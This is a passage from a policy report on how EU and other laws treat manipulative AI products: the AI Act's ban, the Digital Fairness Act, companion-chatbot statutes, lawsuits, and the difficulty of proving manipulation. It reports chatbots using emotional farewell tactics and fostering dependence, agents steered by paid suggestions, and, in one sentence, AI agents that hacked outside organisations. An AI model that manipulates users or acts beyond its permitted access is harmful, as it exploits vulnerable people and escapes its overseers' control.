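Franklin and colleagues objected that an earlier draft covered changes in behaviour but not in preferences. Suppose a woman has come to like provocative posts because of her feed. She isn't acting against her wishes when she reads them. The final text may cover her, because with her old tastes she would have chosen calmer posts, and the Commission now interprets the text as extending to opinions and beliefs. But she knows what she is choosing and enjoys it, so it is hard to say that she can't make an informed decision. The objection therefore still applies to point (a), but less to point (b), which doesn't depend on whether the decision was informed.

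A University of Ottawa dissertation criticises the ban's assumptions about human rationality, because people seldom make decisions as well informed as the Commission describes. Few shoppers know all their options, let alone how a shop's software affects them, so it is unclear what a regulator should count as a normal decision to compare theirs with.

The guidelines partly answer this question. They use the "average consumer" from EU consumer law, who is reasonably well informed and observant. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions. The Commission also lets regulators consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This makes the standard more realistic but harder for companies to predict.

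Critics of the harm threshold can point to the Commission's example of a chatbot that uses subliminal messages to help people stop smoking. The Commission doesn't say that users have agreed to these messages. If bypassing someone's reasoning wrongs them even when they benefit, as Renzo argues about Irving and Tonya, the chatbot wrongs its users. The ban still doesn't apply, because it requires outcome harm, and process harm alone is not enough.

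The European Commission replies that the prohibitions should be narrow because breaking them brings the highest fines in the Act. This is sensible, since a company that risked such a fine and couldn't tell what was banned might drop useful medicine reminders along with the guilt trips. Milder manipulation may still be unlawful, because consumer law doesn't require significant harm.

But high fines are a better reason for the harm threshold than for the ban's other limits. They don't justify making the ban less likely to cover an agent that wastes someone's savings without asking than one that tricks them into agreeing. The Commission is also not entirely consistent. It recommends a narrow reading in general, but a precautionary approach when children, older people or other vulnerable groups might suffer significant harm.

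### Enforcement up to December 2026

Both points have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 7% of that turnover. For most other breaches of the Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

Enforcement of the prohibitions began later, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, and for systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use.

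A complaint about ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, would therefore normally go to the AI Office, and one about a companion app that uses another company's model to a national authority. The AI Office also oversees Instagram's feed, but PPC Land notes that an advertiser on such a platform remains under its national regulator. If Pauline saw the supplement advertised on Instagram, her complaint could involve both the AI Office, which would require her name, and the advertiser's national regulator.

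No case under point (a) or (b) seems to have become public by early December 2026. In September, the Danish regulator Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. These inspections may not have concerned manipulation. The agency enforces five of the Act's prohibitions, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, and one of them, a ban on software that infers employees' emotions at work, would be just as relevant to a call centre.

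In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

The newest prohibition in Article 5 is much more specific, covering AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. It took effect on 2 December 2026. That same day, the European Commission used a separate law on online services to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. A regulator can recognise a nudification app from its output, but applying point (a) requires working out what someone would otherwise have decided.

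## Laws written for one kind of product

None of the seven ways of selling Pauline a useless sleep supplement did enough harm to fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Several other laws have no such threshold, but most cover a single kind of product, such as a social network, a companion app or a car.

The main exception is the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers almost anything a business does to sell to consumers. It bans false claims that a product can cure an illness. It also treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading if doing so is likely to affect what people buy. The firm behind Pauline's pills would probably break these rules whether the claim came from a feed, a chatbot or a robot. But unless a practice is on the directive's list of outright bans, a regulator has to show that it was likely to change an average consumer's decision.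 Lawmakers have increasingly preferred to write specific requirements for particular products.

### Feeds and online interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article's wording. Under Article 27, platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

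In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram undermined this choice by switching users back to the profiled feed, and ordered Meta to keep the feed users had chosen. Meta said it would appeal. The right to switch may help long-standing users less, because in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who left X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to.

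The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue tick suggested that X had verified people who had only paid for the tick. In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found against TikTok over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its recommender system. The DSA has no specific rule against addictive design, so that case relies on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

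The DSA's design ban doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own goods, because the shop isn't a platform. To give similar protection to people buying financial services at a distance, the EU passed almost the same words again as Article 16e of another law (reproduced by Better Regulation). The DSA's ban also excludes practices "covered by" the 2005 directive or by data protection law. Lawyers disagree about what this exclusion means, and on one reading the ban protects businesses that use a platform but not consumers, who arguably need it more.

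### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would extend the DSA's design ban to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An annex would ban certain designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports ten such designs, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked boxes and nagging pop-ups. For some cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

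The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then cover a companion app's message that keeps someone talking for another minute, even if the message does little harm.

Other parts of the proposal are weaker. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and some interactions with AI, but mainly requires companies to let users switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of what happened with cookie banners, where companies made the consent process difficult and people's frustration then became an argument against the EU's privacy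 rules. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in to such features. Meineck (2026) also criticises the proposal, in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (roughly, "Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker of a law").

The companies' argument for an off switch has some merit, since many people like autoplay and would find it tedious to turn on every feature they enjoy. But a switch relies on people noticing that they use a service more than they want to and acting on it, which is hardest for those who most need the switch.

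The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Regulators could consider a misfortune or other circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. If a companion app mentioned Pauline's late husband to sell her pills, her bereavement might qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not, and Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Article 12 instead covers advertising based on profiling that targets minors or uses sensitive data, such as health data. An advertiser who inferred that Pauline had insomnia might therefore break Article 12, but one who paid to reach anyone awake at two in the morning might not.

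### Paid suggestions from shopping agents

Article 26 of the same proposal is the first EU rule drafted for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), people would choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. But if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the user's choice.

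This would help Pauline where the AI Act doesn't, because a payment from the supplement firm would require her agent to ask her before buying, even if it had standing permission. Article 26 would also give companies a reason to fund agents through subscriptions, because an agent with no conflicts of interest could shop without interrupting anyone.

The disclosures this rule requires have the same weakness as other notices. If half the items in Pauline's basket carry one, she may approve them all. The rule also wouldn't apply when a seller gets the agent to choose its product by rewriting the description, as in Allouah and colleagues' experiments, because nobody has paid the provider.

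### Chatbots and companions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Users of companion apps already know this, and experiments on labels suggest that knowing it does little to make a chatbot's arguments less persuasive. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes standalone chatbots as being in a regulatory grey area under the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act. European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote in May that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions.

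Some lawmakers have now written one. The table compares their main rules on influence and dependence.

| Rules | Which services | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use | Avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent; by default, don't reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations; assess risks before release | Proposed 17 September 2026 |
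| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Say that it is an AI if users might think otherwise; have a procedure for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Systems that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue | Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human; have a procedure for suicidal users | In force since November 2025 |
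| China's rules on human-like AI services | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally | In the December 2025 draft: remind users to pause after two hours; stop when they ask to leave; don't use emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions | In force since July 2026 |

Connecticut has also passed a law on companion chatbots. China's draft is the only measure in the table that directly targets the farewell tactics De Freitas and colleagues found. It would also have stopped services from imitating an older user's relatives, a rule that might cover the avatar that looks like Pauline's daughter.

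An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement. The remaining duties are mostly about honesty and crises. People can sue for at least $1,000 per breach.

On 10 September 2026, California expanded its rules with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Companies must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions. Another of the bills bars social media companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, according to *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive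 Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* (Law360).

The KIDS Act is more ambitious, because it regulates how a relationship with a chatbot develops over time as well as what the chatbot says. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message seems harmful, but together they could draw the child away from other people. The company would have to predict this before release, which would be difficult because comfort also makes a companion useful and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover training, when many models learn to be agreeable.

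The limit on memory is easier to check. A tester can tell a chatbot about an argument at school, return the next day and see whether the chatbot mentions it. The proposal makes an exception for safety, since a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could miss a warning. But the chatbot would have to store and recognise such information while ignoring it in ordinary conversation, and a tester might find it hard to tell whether the chatbot used the exception properly.

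The proposal would also generally bar children under 13 from having accounts on social media services that pose certain risks, but let them use AI companions with a parent's permission. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) questions whether evidence supports treating the two differently. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, 16% of those aged 11 and 12 said they regularly used AI companions. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with generative AI. The survey suggests that parents will find it hard to supervise their children's use of companions, but it doesn't establish that companions are more harmful than social media feeds.

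### Lawsuits over companions

Families suing over their children's deaths have mostly relied on ordinary product liability and negligence law, because there were no laws specific to companion chatbots when the children died. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of the app's characters. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this defense so early in the case and let Garcia argue that the app was a defectively designed product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to the deaths.

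Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that features such as its memory and human-like warmth had made him dependent on it. OpenAI denied responsibility. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that his mother attended an event for the new laws in September 2026. The case involved a general chatbot, which a law written only for companion apps might not have covered.

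In 2025, Italy's data protection authority issued the best-known fine for a companion app, €5 million against Luka, the company behind Replika. It found that Luka had broken data protection law by using people's data without a valid legal basis, explaining its data use poorly and having no effective way to check ages. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone, and a company could correct all three faults without changing how its characters behave.

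In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The answers could give regulators a record, which the public lacks, of whether companies knew that a tactic worked.

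### What carmakers may call their software

Rules on influence in cars mainly concern marketing. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because both systems needed a driver's constant attention. An administrative judge agreed, and in December 2025 the department adopted a decision that could have suspended Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to comply. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. In February 2026, the department said it would not suspend the licence. Tesla went to court that month to overturn the finding that it had misled people.

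The department relied on rules against misleading vehicle advertising, so it didn't have to prove that a name had caused a crash or led any particular driver to overtrust the car. But the case took more than three years, and Tesla kept selling cars under the disputed names for most of that time.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. The government can reserve terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and a business commits the first offence if it uses them for another vehicle. In 2025 the government consulted on protecting terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". The second offence is marketing an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without a person monitoring it. A list of reserved terms makes advertisements easy to check, and the broader offence would cover a misleading new name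 that isn't on the list. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

Neither regime covers what a car's assistant says after the car is sold. A paid suggestion to stop at a pharmacy would fall under general consumer law.

### Robots, toys and headsets

Laws on robots mainly deal with injuries, although the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, mentions risks to mental health from connected products. New rules on machinery will apply from January 2027 and require manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that working near a machine may cause. A charming robot could meet that requirement and still talk Pauline into buying pills, because doing so would not cause her stress.

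Whether medical-device law covers a product depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates Paro, the robot seal, as a medical device, but a similar toy sold for companionship would not be covered. In the EU, manufacturers of medical devices must support their claims with clinical evidence and may not mislead people about what a device does. Those rules would require evidence that Walter's robot helps him take his tablets, but the robot could meet that requirement by making him feel guilty.

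The EU has gone further for toys. A regulation that entered into force in January 2026 will require manufacturers of digital toys to consider children's mental health, but only from August 2030. A talking toy sold this Christmas may have been thrown away by then.

Headsets have no equivalent of the toy rules. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which can include a heart rate that reveals something about a person's health. Article 50 of the AI Act requires businesses to tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data. A shop using a chatbot that adapted to pulse and pupil size, like the one in Wei and colleagues' experiment, would probably have to tell its customers, but the chatbot could still adapt to them after that. The law has no specific duty for an avatar that copies a customer's nods, since it can do this without inferring any emotion.

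### One language model in three products

Suppose a company sells the same language model as a website chatbot, a talking bear for six-year-olds and an assistant in a car. In all three, the model remembers earlier conversations, hints at a secret when the user says goodbye, and recommends biscuits from a firm that pays for the mention.

| Rule | Website chatbot | Talking bear | Car assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
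| 2005 directive: don't hide paid promotion | Applies | Applies, with a ban on urging children to buy or to pester their parents | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 50: make clear that it is an AI | Applies unless obvious | Applies unless obvious | Applies unless obvious |
| DSA, Article 25: no manipulative interface | Only if it is part of an online platform | No | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed): no manipulative interface | Would apply | Would probably apply | Would probably apply |
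| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed): avoid emotional dependence | Would apply if minors can use it | Would probably apply | Doubtful, unless it is also a general chatbot for minors |
| EU toy regulation, from 2030: consider mental health | No | Will apply | No |
| EU vehicle safety rules: detect distracted drivers | No | No | Apply to the car, not to what the assistant says |
| California's SB 243: break reminders for known minors | Applies if it can sustain a relationship | Applies if it can sustain a relationship | Doubtful, if people use it only for driving and music |

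The entries for the Digital Fairness Act assume that it defines "online interface" as broadly as the Digital Services Act (DSA) does. The DSA's definition includes any software, and a narrower one could exclude a bear without a screen.

The company has duties about mental health when it puts the model into the bear, but most of them no longer apply when it moves the model to the car, even if the same six-year-old is in the back seat. A rule about distraction does apply in the car, but the system it requires tracks the driver's eyes, so it wouldn't detect a driver who kept looking at the road while wondering what the secret was.

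The company can also avoid duties by changing one feature. New York's definition of a companion requires a system to remember its users, so if the company removed the model's memory, it would no longer have to give the reminders there. Removing memory may also make users less dependent, but the hint of a secret could still work, since it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

The ban on hidden advertising applies to all three products, although lawmakers wrote it in 2005 with none of them in mind. It prohibits a specific practice by sellers, so it doesn't matter which machine delivers the message.

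### The case for specific rules and the case for general ones

Specific rules are easier to test. Anyone can check whether a chatbot gives a reminder after three hours, but applying the KIDS Act's phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" will take experts, long studies and probably a court.

Specific rules can also bring bigger penalties. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The Federal Trade Commission could seek a large civil penalty because a 2010 law sets specific duties for online subscriptions. The general US ban on unfair and deceptive practices doesn't normally allow such a penalty for a first offence.

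General rules haven't kept deceptive designs off the market. A 2022 study for the European Commission found that 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers used at least one such design, although the 2005 directive already prohibited many such designs. Domínguez de Olazábal blames the complex assessments that regulators must make to prove that a practice is unfair. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that EU laws also leave companies unsure which standard they have to meet, because the laws describe these designs with different verbs, including "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert".

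However, a rule that is easy to test can still miss the problem. People who chatted with the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments said goodbye after 15 minutes or less, so they would never have seen a reminder set for three hours. A company could obey California's and New York's reminder rules and keep using all the farewell tactics.

Product definitions also go out of date. The EU agreed the DSA in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and its main categories don't fit a chatbot well. British ministers had a similar difficulty when they planned age limits for chatbots designed for sexual relationships. According to the law firm CMS, critics objected that the limits would miss general companion apps in which users create intimate characters themselves. The government also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate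 Functionality* interprets this as reaching general systems from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The wording covers a function in any product, though a court will have to decide what "intimate" means.

Defenders of general rules think regulators have underused them. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* argues that the 2005 directive already prohibits designs that keep people online longer than they would otherwise stay, because such designs are an aggressive practice that exerts undue influence. If that is right, Europe needed more enforcement rather than a new law. The Tesla case partly supports this view, since a general rule against misleading advertising worked on a product that legislators hadn't foreseen, but the case took so long that it also supports the critics.

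### Combining them

The Digital Fairness Act keeps the general ban on unfair practices, adds a ban on manipulative interfaces and lists designs that are always illegal. A regulator could use the list for familiar tricks and the general bans for new ones, and the Commission could later add new tricks to the list. Changing the 2005 directive's list requires a new law, which is slow. In 2017, for example, the Commission began to address the sale of different versions of a product under the same branding. The EU passed a rule against it in 2019 but didn't add the practice to the list, and member states had until the end of 2021 to put the rule into national law.

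Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to update the list but think it should cover the whole list, including offline practices. Otherwise a trick could be easier to ban on a website than in a shop. The proposal's critics also worry, on constitutional grounds, that the Commission could add outright bans that no parliament had voted for. That worry seems manageable if the list contains only precisely described designs, but adding "emotional manipulation by a chatbot" would amount to a new general ban.

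The DSA Observatory (2026) instead proposed rewriting the general ban to cover every influence a person meets online and to state explicitly that businesses must not exploit the advantage their data and design give them. This would cover an app that learned when Pauline was most tired, whatever tactic it then used. But nearly every online business knows more than its customers, so regulators would need examples of when using that knowledge becomes exploitation.

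Before the proposal appeared, the law firm Freshfields warned that new rules would overlap with existing ones and could ban features that people value. Overlap costs companies money, but it can also help them if they can use compliance with one law as an excuse for breaking another. A company might provide the off switch that Article 17 requires and then argue that its feed's autoplay can't be manipulative. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the final text to rule out this defence. It should, because combining specific duties with a general one works only if a company that has met the specific duties can still break the general one. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, think the Act could combine consumer protection, competition and legal certainty if authorities enforce it consistently.

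Article 26 may be the best model for future rules because it is based on what the software does. Any product that makes contracts for a consumer must disclose payments and ask, whether it is an app, a fridge or a car. Lawmakers could similarly require any system that converses with people to stop when they ask to leave. The rule would be as easy to test as a three-hour reminder and would apply to the website, the bear and the car.

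Even a combined consumer law covers only trade. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that a campaign uses to argue for a candidate, because the chatbot sells nothing, though EU rules on political advertising may require a label if someone pays for it. Consumer law doesn't protect people at work either, because they aren't acting as consumers. A separate directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bars delivery and ride-hailing platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. This could cover an alert that keeps a tired driver on the road, but not the same alert from a warehouse's scheduling software, because the directive protects only people who work through platforms.

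## Proving that manipulation happened

Suppose Pauline buys the sleep supplement after her care robot says it is worried about her, and a regulator takes up her case. To prove manipulation, the regulator would have to show that the robot's words caused the purchase, that they did so by impairing her judgement rather than informing it, and that a company is responsible for them. The AI Act's ban would also require significant harm.

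### Compared with what?

People also change for reasons unrelated to software, and Pauline might have bought the pills anyway after a bad week. The regulator therefore has to compare what she did with what she would have done without the software. Comparing her with how she was before is simple but misleading. Carroll and colleagues point out in their review of definitions that this comparison treats every significant change as harmful, even when a news feed leaves someone better informed.

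In their work on simulated feeds, Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate how people's preferences would have shifted naturally. Ideally they would have observed someone who took in everything on a service, not just the few items a recommender selects. Since nobody can take in everything, they used random recommendations as a stand-in. Their user model predicts someone's next choice, adds it to the record and predicts again, simulating that user's future under any recommender, including a random one.

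Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check these estimates against the truth. They scored a system trained for long-run engagement by how much users whose preferences had shifted naturally would have valued its choices. The true score was −1.09, but the model's estimate was 2.05, which made a bad system look good. The model correctly ranked that system below one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. A regulator could use such a method to decide which of two designs to investigate, but not to tell a court how much a feed had changed anyone. Nobody could check the estimate for real users, because their preferences can't be observed directly.

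Manipulation is harder to prove in heavy users. A man who has scrolled a feed for three hours a day since he was 13 may have few tastes that formed without it. Comparing him with light users wouldn't isolate the feed's influence, since whatever makes them scroll less may also make them think differently. Taking the feed away wouldn't undo its influence either, since he would probably keep following the accounts it had led him to. Critics conclude that people like him have no baseline unaffected by the system, and they are probably right.

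A court may instead be able to ask what the person would have done if the same system had left out the disputed technique. De Freitas and colleagues made this comparison when they tested manipulative farewells against a neutral one. It works for a robot's plea or a hidden payment, but not for a feed, where the ranking itself is in dispute and can't be removed without putting another ranking in its place.

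A person's own wishes are another baseline. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. If the man said 20 minutes a day and spent three hours, he has a complaint that doesn't depend on a theory of natural change. His later approval would be weaker evidence, because a feed that changed his tastes may also have changed what he approves of.

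### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users buy the supplement, and a regulator suspects that a new version of the chatbot has raised this to 10.5%. To find out, it could randomly give half of a group of users the old version and half the new one. The number of people needed in each half is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

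Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who buy with each version. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For shares of 10% and 10.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.184 ÷ 0.000025, or roughly 58,000 people per group. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number.

Robot studies are far smaller. Suppose a study has 30 people in each group, and half comply when the robot asks neutrally. The study can reliably detect the effect of a plea only if the plea raises compliance by about 32 points, to 82%. If the plea raised it by 10 points, the study would miss the effect nearly nine times in ten, and the manufacturer could cite the result as evidence that its robot was harmless.

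Small effects still matter when a product has many users. An effect of half a percentage point among 100 million users amounts to 500,000 people. The company could detect that effect by testing about 0.1% of its users, but outsiders would struggle to. An experiment with 4,965 people, as many as Gauthier and colleagues had on X, could detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 12.5%, even with people split evenly into two groups.

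Even a perfect experiment wouldn't identify those 500,000 people. If the new version put nobody off buying, 100 of every 105 buyers would have bought the pills anyway, so the chance that any one of them bought because of the new version is just under 5%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so every buyer who relied on this statistic alone would lose. The new version would have to more than double the share of buyers, to over 20%, before the statistic met that standard for an individual buyer. Pauline would have a stronger case with a transcript in which she refuses the pills twice and gives in only after the robot pleads.

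The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, will make some claims easier. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. But the directive covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so someone manipulated into buying useless pills couldn't use it to recover the money.

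### Impaired reasoning and responsibility

A large experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's decisions without showing how. Counting manipulative cues doesn't solve this problem, because in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues the cues didn't consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded.

Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable too. They may not know how it works, and Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. A better test would change one thing about the influence. For example, researchers could tell some customers about a hidden payment before they decide. If a smaller share of them buy than of customers who weren't told, the secrecy probably mattered.

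Personalisation also makes manipulation harder to prove, a point Carroll and colleagues take from the legal scholar Lauren Willis. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, but this test is poorly suited to one that software has aimed at a particular person at a particular moment of her day. A company may also generate so many versions that it can't recover the one she saw.

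Some laws require proof that someone intended the influence, and others don't. Rules against manipulating financial markets require intent in the US but not in the UK. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require it, but Willis notes that courts still treat it as key evidence. This is a problem when a system has learned a tactic that nobody at the company chose.

### Who holds the records

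Each kind of product leaves different evidence, and usually the company holds most of it.

| Record | What it can show | What it often lacks | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's own experiments | How a change in ranking affected large, randomly chosen groups | What users believed or wanted | The platform, regulators and, in principle, vetted researchers in the EU |
| Private chat logs | Both sides of the conversation | What the person did afterwards | The company and the user |
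| Recordings from a robot in the home | What the robot said and how the person reacted | Conversations the manufacturer didn't save | The manufacturer, sometimes the family or care home |
| Headset motion data | Reactions from moment to moment | The scene the person was reacting to | The headset maker and app developer |
| A car's event recorder | Speed, braking and steering around a crash | What the driver believed, and any paid suggestions | Crash investigators |
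| An agent's action log | Pages it visited and what it bought | Why it rejected an option | The agent's provider, sometimes the user |

Chats are harder for outsiders to study than feeds. Researchers can collect public posts and see what an algorithm promotes, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, says in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that outside audits therefore take a long time and may depend on users donating their conversations. Users who donate may differ from those who don't, especially if the conversations are embarrassing.

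If the manufacturer had kept her robot's recordings, Pauline could use data protection law to ask for them, as the Uber drivers did for their pay records. The recordings would show what the robot said to her, but they wouldn't be enough to show what she would have done if it had said something else.

Sharing headset data for research risks identifying people even after their names are removed, because software can recognise them by how they move. Event recorders, which new cars in the EU must have, raise fewer privacy problems because they keep only a few seconds of data around a crash. But that also means they can't show how a driver came to overtrust the car over the previous six months.

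An agent's log may be the easiest record to misread. If the log shows that the agent dropped the cheapest pills, an investigator would want to repeat the search with the payment removed. But by then the prices, the product pages and the model may all have changed. To make the test possible, the provider would have to save the pages and the model version as well as the list of actions.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

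Platforms used to share data voluntarily and could stop at any time. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Article 40 of the DSA now gives researchers a legal route to data from the largest platforms and search engines.

Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, but a national regulator has to vet them before they can get anything else. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for most of these platforms, lists seven criteria. Among other things, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and show that they need the data to study risks to the EU as a whole. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research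 centre, says that this route can cover people's recommendation histories and a company's internal documents. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own experiments, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Those results would be the most useful for proving manipulation, because few outside researchers can recruit 116,000 people for an experiment.

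The vetted route has produced very little so far. One team requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a rejection almost four months later for failing five of the seven criteria, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At that point nobody had obtained any data, an official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

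The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a dispute over how specific requests for data must be. Companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers worry that strict rules would keep them from finding risks nobody has anticipated. The researchers have the better argument about manipulation, because they can't name a tactic that a system has learned on its own until they have seen the data. But a request for everyone's recommendation history would reveal a lot about people's private lives, so some limit is reasonable.

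Most of the products in the table fall outside Article 40, including care robots, cars and smaller companion apps. ChatGPT is a partial exception. In August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would have to meet the law's strictest duties by January 2027. But the Commission classified it as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. If it doesn't count, researchers may have trouble getting data on conversations in which people ask for personal advice.

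The Commission doesn't have to wait for researchers, because it can request information from the largest services and open its own investigations, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*.

### Acting without proof of an individual case

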